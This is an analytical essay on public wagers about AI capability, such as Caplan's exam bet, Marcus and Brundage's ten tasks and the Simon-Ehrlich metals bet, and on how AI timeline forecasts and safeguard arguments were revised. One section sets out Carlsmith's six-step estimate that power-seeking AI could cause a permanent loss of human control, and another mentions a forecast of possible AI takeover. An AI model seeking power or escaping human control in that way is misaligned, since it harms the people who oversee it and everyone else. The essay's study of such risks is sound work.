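The economist Bryan Caplan has bet against AI on several questions, so his wagers show how one person treats capability and danger separately.

In January 2023, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". Barnett bet against him, though he was still on the sceptical side of his own two wagers. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six latest midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each, and grade the answers as if a student had written them. Caplan owes Barnett $500 if the AI earns an A on at least five, and otherwise keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex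 Tabarrok.

One of Caplan's readers objected that someone who always predicts a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that changes the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

Three months later OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

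Those remarks allow a rough estimate of how much his view changed. If each exam in 2029 had a 50% chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of at least five A's in six would be 7/64, or 11%. After GPT-4's result, he gave Barnett an 85–90% chance of winning. Moving from 11% to that range requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 45 to 75, far more than the nine in the running example. This estimate is too precise, because an AI that does well on one exam will probably do well on the others, but he clearly changed his mind a lot.

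Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam during training, though friends assured him it hadn't. His *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* quotes the Gospel story of Thomas, who would not believe until he had seen for himself, and then reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam. The wager formally stays open until 2029.

Caplan's view of the danger did not change in the same way. Caplan (2017) had called Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful" and paid him $100, which Yudkowsky must repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. (For Yudkowsky this amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.) *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan's second bet on the same terms, $250 against $500, with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Under these terms, the world has not ended if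 biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth. Caplan wrote that he still scoffed at the prospect of AI ending the world. The second bet probably came after GPT-4 had passed the exams, because Colbourn remarked in 2024, while arranging another bet, that he could not get Caplan interested.

Caplan can, without contradiction, think that AI will get A's in economics and see almost no chance of human extinction. But his general argument in 2023 was that new technologies disappoint, and he called GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule". If his low estimate of the danger also depended on that rule, the exception should have raised the estimate a little, but he hasn't said whether it did.

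Colbourn's other bet is the clearest test of a risk estimate. Vasco Grilo paid him €10,000 on terms like Caplan's, with a deadline at the end of 2027 (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Suppose Colbourn thought AGI was equally likely to arrive at any moment in those five years and expected doom to follow at once. The bet covers about three and a half of the five years, so he should have put the chance of doom by the deadline at 63% (0.7 × 90%) and the chance of survival at 37%. Survival would then be 2.7 times as likely on Grilo's view as on Colbourn's. Colbourn could answer that doom may come some time after AGI, and he said when they agreed the bet that he would have been more comfortable with a five-year term.

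Colbourn planned to give the money to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, while Grilo had become sceptical about spending on existential risk and wanted to win more money for animal welfare. The wager doesn't imply either position, and a participant in the discussion who was worried about AI also offered to bet against Colbourn.

### Wagers that are still open

Marcus and Brundage disagree about the pace of AI progress but much less about safeguards. In December 2024, they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect a profit. Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's probability from the odds.

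An ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, and two need professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without invented cases. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages the six easier tasks, Brundage needs it to manage two of these four to win. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, and the judges' literary taste could affect the outcome.

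The terms have already changed once. After Litt raised concerns about the proof task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who designed it, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that build on results already in computer-checked libraries. An AI would have to convert all 20 papers.

Both men commented on danger and safeguards when they made the bet. Brundage expected very rapid progress but was not sure it was ideal, and he thought there should be "brakes". Marcus worried about rapid progress without major progress in aligning AI with human values. No one could have guessed from their positions on safeguards alone which of them expected AI to succeed.

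Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning, though they also thought AI 99% likely to be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030. He has since written articles for Fortune, including one in February 2025 on the failure of scaling alone to produce AGI and one in May 2026, with two co-authors, on the lack of a good test for 1,200 American AI bills. The wager has a year left, and neither Marcus nor Brundage has had to explain a loss.

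A larger bet from August 2026 concerns the economy. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year at any time before 2034. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems are left out of the population even if official statistics come to include them. The odds imply a probability of 20%, but MacAskill's side may well think such growth is more likely than that, because they would win only in a world so rich that the money would matter less.

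The terms mention safety once. If MacAskill wins, Moll must give the $40,000 he owes to a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing existential risk. The document doesn't record how dangerous any of the five think AI is.

Caplan's wager with Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the funder Open Philanthropy, comes closer to combining benefit and danger in one question. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that the change is dramatic enough, in either direction, by the end of 2044. A win would show that Karnofsky was right about the size of the change, but it would not show whether he was right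 to worry.

### A finished wager on scarcity

The best-known public bet between an optimist and a pessimist ended in 1990, so it shows how a loser reacts after years of argument. The economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and two colleagues accepted in 1980. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference. If it fell, they would.

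The world's population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, yet the metals lost over half their real value. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He told the journalist John Tierney that the bet didn't mean anything, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says on the way down that all is well so far. Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise eventually, but he worried more about the planet's ability to absorb the damage people do to it.

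Simon offered to bet again, for up to $20,000, on any resource and any later date, but Ehrlich did not accept. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new wager on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, which these trends measured only indirectly. Each man was willing to bet on the quantities he thought mattered, but they no longer agreed on which quantities those were.

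Ehrlich had a better case than his loss to Simon suggests. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that he would have won the same bet in more than 60% of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Simon's defenders reply that real metal prices have tended to fall over much longer periods. Prices swing so much within a decade that one ten-year bet could not settle an argument about the next century.

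This kind of luck affected some AI wagers more than others. Litt conceded more than three years early, so moving the deadline by a year would not have changed the result. The olympiad result came in the last of the four permitted years and depended on an unusually easy set of problems. Barnett's two wagers fall somewhere in between. He lost partly because he chose tests that were easier than they looked, but the trends on those tests were public and he hadn't checked them.

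### How the losers reacted

Six people in these cases have lost or come to expect to lose, counting Christiano's forecast as a bet.

| Reaction | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded and revised widely | Barnett, Litt | 2 |
| Conceded narrowly | Caplan, on the exams | 1 |
| Disputed the terms | None | 0 |
| Moved to a new claim | Ehrlich | 1 |
| Gave no account of a wider revision | Besiroglu, Christiano | 2 |

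Some of these placements are debatable. Barnett's first reaction was narrow, since he blamed the MATH test and barely changed his date for AGI. He revised his views more widely months later. Litt revised his view of the pace of mathematics, of the skills it takes and of his own earlier comments, but someone who wanted him to reconsider AI as a whole could call that narrow. Caplan conceded the point about GPT-4 but not the wager. Ehrlich paid at once and then denied that the result meant anything, which is similar to disputing the terms afterwards. Besiroglu's later bet on fast progress suggests that he had revised his views a good deal, but he gave no reasons when he conceded.

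In these statements, none of the five who lost bets on AI claimed to have been nearly right, though Tetlock's experts often did. Litt and Barnett gave specific reasons why they had been wrong, and both conceded before the terms required it. Precise written terms and an opponent awaiting payment may leave less room for excuses than Tetlock's questionnaires did. Alternatively, people who agree to such terms may already be more willing to admit mistakes.

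None of the five gave a new estimate of AI risk or a new position on safeguards when they lost. They had no obligation to, because they had bet on what AI could do. But this record therefore can't answer the harder question of whether losing a bet on AI capability distorts a person's later view of its danger. The closest case is Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet in 2022 to argue against an alarm.

The evidence is also thin. Caplan is a party to four of these wagers, Barnett and Besiroglu to three each, and Colbourn to two, so a handful of people account for most of the record. They chose to bet, and most people don't. Colbourn had offered on social media to bet up to $250,000, and in nearly a year only one person accepted, for about $30. The record also has no comparison group. Barnett's median date for a transformed world moved 23 years closer in about two years, but in that time ChatGPT and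 GPT-4 changed the expectations of many people who hadn't bet.

Everyone who lost a bet on AI had expected slower progress, so the record doesn't show how believers in rapid progress behave when they lose. Among their failed forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that a certain line of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Neither man had a named opponent to pay.

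Several public bets on AI will be settled in the next few years. Remmelt and Abramovitch's wager on a crash in the AI market expires at the end of December 2026. Brundage's and Colbourn's deadlines fall a year later, and Yudkowsky's in January 2030. If Brundage loses, he will have to explain why AI completed fewer than eight tasks, and his call for brakes on AI will face the same question that Barnett and Besiroglu never answered. If Colbourn and Yudkowsky are alive to repay their loans, a researcher could ask both for their risk estimates before and after they pay.

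## Published AI timelines, their revisions, and the safeguards argued from them

Several well-known AI forecasters have kept their old estimates public and explained why they changed them. Besides progress, some of these records cover danger and safeguards, which the wagers mostly did not.

### Dates that stay twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Such a date is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster may well have retired before it passes.

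Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The predicted dates did not cluster near the end of each predictor's expected lifetime, as they would if the theory were true.

They reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later found that they had misread a column in their own spreadsheet. The column recorded how people had justified their predictions, not who was an expert. Both men agreed that they had made the mistake. When Grace's group sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Loyalty to their field may have made them more optimistic, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to go into it.

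### Cotra's calculation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She then projected when developers would have that much computation, counting better algorithms as extra computation, and got a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, listing several changes to her assumptions. She wrote that most of them came from further thought and conversation rather than from events in the world.

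In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for the largest error in Cotra's forecast. She had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% she had assumed. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. With the corrected figures, a later version of her model gives 2030 as the date for transformative AI.

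Cotra had said in the report that she had researched algorithms least. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match an old image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower.

Her report was about dates, not rules. It affected safeguards mainly through Open Philanthropy's grants, which were later disputed.

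### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2021 draft that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the views as personal, rough and unstable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

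| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

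Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% in a one-sentence note, without saying which steps had changed. Only the first step is about how soon AI will arrive, and becoming certain of it would have raised the estimate only to 7.9%, so he must have raised his probability for at least one later step.

Small changes in the same direction would have been enough. Multiplying the odds of each step by 1.5 would have raised his total from 5% to 11%. By the same arithmetic, someone slightly too sceptical at every step ends up with a total that is far too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland made the related complaint that asking how a catastrophe could happen, instead of how humanity could reach a state where one is very unlikely, biases people towards low estimates.

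In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argued that anyone who can foresee being more alarmed once they see powerful AI should be more alarmed now. The same rule applied to the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. The 2021 report assessed a danger but did not argue for particular safeguards, so it contains no policy position to compare with later ones.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

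*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. The nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, later collected both men's past forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

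| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred from another answer) | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's forecast of 2060 was based partly on a rule of thumb that people in AI safety are biased towards short timelines. Correcting for this suspected bias made his forecast worse. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, where the superforecasters' forecasts had also been wrong.

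When the scenario came out, both men thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians were later because AGI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much sooner. Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they also kept the year because "it would be annoying to change". The title therefore committed them to a date that their forecasts did not quite support.

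Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. They paid the blogger titotal a $500 bounty for finding several of the mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of the model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. Newspapers reported a retreat, some by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

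Published AGI timelines moved earlier again in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their median AGI forecasts about 18 months earlier because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought, and because one of Anthropic's new models had impressed Kokotajlo.

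In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All the authors now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

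The forecasters moved their dates by years in both directions while journalists watched, so they weren't simply stubborn. They may have given the November evidence extra weight because it brought them back to the year in their title, and that is harder to rule out. But people with no such title to defend also moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who had once given AI less than an 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. They aren't a proper comparison group, since Mowshowitz chose whom to write about and also has a section on the many sceptics.

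The authors' advice became more urgent when their forecast dates moved earlier, but it did not soften when the dates moved later. The 2025 scenario was explicitly not a recommendation. As their median forecasts moved towards 2030 and 2035, they kept saying that AGI might come soon and that people should prepare. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In November they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced development.

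Giving the same advice to prepare after pushing back a timeline could reflect a bias towards alarm, but it could also be consistent. A person whose median moves from 2028 to 2030 still thinks AGI could easily arrive within two years, and the advice depended more on that possibility than on the median.

### A sceptic's annual scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing critic of AI hype, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted, for example, that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that he wouldn't live to see a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

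Brooks leaves the original dates in place and comments on them each year, so he can't quietly revise them. But he grades himself, and a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the date. He also gives no probabilities, such as "10% by 2030", so it is impossible to say how much a surprising year should have changed his view.

Brooks connected his view of progress to safeguards. When Elon Musk called for AI regulation in 2017, Brooks asked what present behaviour it would change, and said that self-driving Teslas were the real regulatory issue. His scorecard covers self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, but not regulation, so he doesn't test that judgment in his annual reviews.

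### Were the early numbers too respectable?

Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their estimates towards greater urgency, and some critics think social pressure had shaped the original figures. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had promoted badly reasoned estimates of long timelines and low risks, and let these estimates control funding. He compared this group to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. He believes that people who wanted grants knew what the funder hoped to hear.

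A milder version of the charge doesn't assume dishonesty. If Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted some other figure until the date looked reasonable, and her model was flexible enough to allow this. Kokotajlo says in the same discussion that he went through her spreadsheet at the time, changed the figures he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. He disagreed mainly about how much computation AGI needs. Alexander reached the same year by pointing to the growth rates. Making both changes would give an even earlier date, so agreement on 2030 doesn't show that the model was right all along. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, and acknowledged that people, including himself, tend to fit models to what they already believe.

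But social pressure isn't needed to explain why Cotra got the date wrong. She knew of only two studies of algorithmic progress, and even the unadjusted 1.7-fold figure from the one she used was far below the true rate of about 3-fold. She and Carlsmith also revised their numbers before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed public opinion. An engineer who worked on a later Open Philanthropy model with earlier dates wrote that its argument was in place by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release, although it came out afterwards.

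One participant pointed out that Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Open Philanthropy was therefore far ahead of most outsiders, which weakens the idea that outsiders copied the funder but leaves open whether outside scepticism held the funder back. Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept secret, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, public and private views did differ, though for strategic reasons and not to look respectable.

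The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer anonymously, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, the same figure Carlsmith gave for a different event. Anonymous experts may still avoid numbers that would sound extreme to their colleagues. But Carlsmith could have reached 5% without outside pressure, by answering six separate questions cautiously.

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, defended his decisions more than his predictions. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. He argues that a 10% chance by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent action, and says he spent a lot of time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, because he thinks researchers funded "just in case" tend to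 produce harmful papers.

### "It is far off, so rules can wait"

Published timelines often support one of two arguments about safeguards. The argument for waiting usually runs like this:

1. AI that could cause a catastrophe is decades away.
2. Existing law can deal with the harms that today's AI causes.
3. People will see the danger coming, with enough time to write rules and enforce them.
4. Later rules will be better, because their authors will know what they are regulating.
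5. Rules written now would slow useful work.

The argument for waiting depends mostly on the distant date, and people who first gave that date years ago may still be relying on it without having rechecked it. A median alone also gives too little information. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give their August forecasts for when an AI could replace all of a company's programmers. Lifland had the latest median, January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. If new rules needed three years to take effect and work on them had started that August, they would have been ready in August 2029, and Lifland thought it almost as likely as not that the AI would arrive first. Someone who relies on a distant date therefore has to be confident that AI will not come early, as well as thinking that it will probably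 come late.

Brooks has defended a version of the argument that depends less on the date. In a 2017 essay, he argued that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly, because people will first live with many less capable machines and adapt to them. That reasoning would fail if AI began to speed up its own development, even as late as 2050. Evidence about how much AI helps AI researchers therefore matters to his argument as much as evidence about dates.

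### "It is near, so emergency measures are needed"

The case that the AI Futures Project makes for a pause has roughly these steps:

1. An AI that can replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027.
2. Companies will then use it to build far more capable systems very quickly.
3. Nobody will know by then how to make such systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend.
4. Ordinary laws would come too late.
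5. A pause would buy useful time, and rivals would not simply overtake whoever paused.

The third claim in this argument is a forecast about safety research, and the dates can make it easy to overlook. If AI speeds up all research, it may speed up safety research too. Lifland has considered this and still thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Someone could accept every date in the argument and still disagree with him about that.

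Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down but rejects a pause, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. He wants to stop AI research and development first, as a sign of seriousness, and to resume as slowly as possible only if negotiations fail. Critics of a pause, as summarised in Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, say that defenders against misuse need hands-on experience. These disagreements are not about whether AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

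Short AI timelines can also lead people to plan badly. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes people who abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. Such a project is still valuable if there is a fair chance that 2029 will be an ordinary year.

### Safeguards that suit both views

| Safeguard | If dangerous AI is decades away | If it is a year or two away |
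|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessments and incident reports | Reveal present harms, and show whether the distant date still holds | Needed at once |
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Build up expertise before it matters | Give outsiders their only view of unreleased systems |
| Legal power to block a dangerous model | Costs little while nobody uses it | Governments may soon need it |
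| Immediate pause | High cost, little benefit | Depends on rivals and on how people use the time |

Amodei proposes versions of the first three, and Lifland supports them, but the two disagree about a pause. In an open letter quoted by Reece (2026), employees of AI companies ask for something similar, saying that society "may need the option to buy time". That option is useful on either timeline, provided the government can't easily abuse it.

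A rule that applies only above a stated level of capability should appeal to sceptics in particular, because someone who is sure that no AI will reach that level for thirty years should expect the rule to affect nobody until then. A sceptic who opposes it anyway needs another reason, and there are good ones, such as the cost of testing or the fear that officials will lower the threshold. Lifland's group currently prefers a different tool, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because people can't yet measure a model's risk well enough to agree on when it is too high.

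### What a six-week delay is worth

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The company will have better algorithms when training starts, so it mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. The effect of the delay depends heavily on the size of that help, as a simplified calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's own model, shows. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, a six-week delay would set progress back about two and a half days. If it would have made research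 50% faster, the setback would be 14 days. If progress came mostly from larger training runs and hardly at all from research, the setback would be nearly the whole six weeks.

The ranking of policies depends on the same assumption. As an experiment, Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this rule, if followed throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei recommends making law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A sceptic who thinks AI models contribute nothing to AI research should expect these waiting periods to have no effect on progress, and should consider the six-week training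 delay the more serious measure.

METR's findings had just differed sharply from the predictions of the model behind these estimates, and the forecasters had not settled on an explanation. They had also changed the model in August, when they began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly to study policies like this one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits in a footnote that they may have chosen some figures to fit their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results beforehand. A low estimate suits people who are asking for a much longer pause. But Lifland also said that the true delay was probably slightly longer than the estimate, and he called the 14-day rule, which came from the same company, "non-negligible".

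Even if the model is wrong and the full six weeks count, six weeks is far less than the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs. His view that the delay is far too short therefore depends on his forecast of how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI, for which he has no comparable model, and not on the two-to-three-day figure. That figure also measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to spend the time on security and alignment. A reader who thinks six weeks of that work could prevent a serious failure could accept Lifland's estimate and still think the delay worthwhile.

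## Forecasts and risk statements from people who earn money from AI

Amodei announced the six-week delay five weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A delay could worry investors or reassure them, and his own wealth depends on how they react. Outsiders still rely on people in his position because few others see the most capable systems before release.

### Forecasts by employer

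The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives little support to the common assumption that staff at AI companies expect faster progress than other experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, on every question where the answer clearly indicated faster or slower progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The extra 12 are weak evidence of a real difference, because the same people answered many related questions, so one group's unusual view could produce several significant differences.

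But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a comparison could easily miss a moderate difference between those companies' staff and everyone else. The people who run the leading companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel rejected dates that early.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 in AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It mostly pools the industry and policy staff as "AI experts", which makes the comparison less clear, because a think-tank researcher and an engineer with company shares have different stakes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version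 of the survey in February 2026, so the two samples can be compared. The table gives medians. "Growth" is the yearly growth of the US economy in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030, Chicago Fed survey | Same, panel | Growth, Chicago Fed survey | Same, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
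| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% | Not surveyed | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

People who work on AI gave rapid progress a slightly higher chance than economists did, by five percentage points in one sample and three in the other. The economists in one sample gave it twice the chance that those in the other did, so the forecasts apparently depended more on who agreed to take part and when they answered than on who employed them. Opinions also varied widely within each group. In the Chicago Fed survey, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of slow progress at 16.5% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

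The difference in expected economic growth under capable AI is steadier, at about two percentage points in both samples. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, and one growing at 3.5% takes about 20. The panel's computer scientists, a separate group from its industry staff, expected almost as much growth as the AI experts. That suggests the difference has more to do with training in economics, or with working closely on AI, than with who pays a person's salary.

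Karger and colleagues asked about economic harm from AI but not about catastrophe. If progress is rapid, their AI experts expected 8% unemployment in 2050, while their economists expected 6%. The AI experts forecast more growth than the economists did, but a smaller share of output for workers (40% against 45%) and lower earnings for the typical household ($95,000 against $100,000). Someone who owns stock in AI companies might welcome part of that forecast, since a smaller share for workers means a larger one for owners, but high unemployment would also bring demands for new taxes and rules.

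The AI experts' answers on policy don't suggest that they were seeking money for their industry. Only 35% supported a federal programme to speed up AI research at a cost of 0.4% of US output a year, compared with 56% of economists, a gap unlikely to arise by chance even in samples this small. More AI experts than economists supported a tax on AI companies' electricity use (42% against 31%), though that difference could easily be chance. However, half the AI experts work in policy, and some industry staff may have feared that the federal money would go to rivals.

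### Influence, self-selection and inside knowledge

Even a large and reliable gap between forecasts from people at different employers wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's mind. Suppose 200 equally qualified people are choosing jobs. Half of them give rapid progress a 10% chance and the other half give it 30%. People who expect more from AI are keener to work on it, so 60 people from the 30% group and 20 from the 10% group join AI companies. The average forecast is then 25% inside the companies and about 17% outside them. This gap of about eight points is larger than any the two surveys found between economists and AI experts, and it arises without anyone changing their mind.

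Self-selection can also hide an employer's influence. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid AI companies or resign, while company shares may make those who remain more optimistic about the speed of progress but no less able to read the evidence. If so, the employer's effects on risk estimates and timelines will be mixed up with the effect of who stayed away or left. Two opposite effects of similar size would look like no effect.

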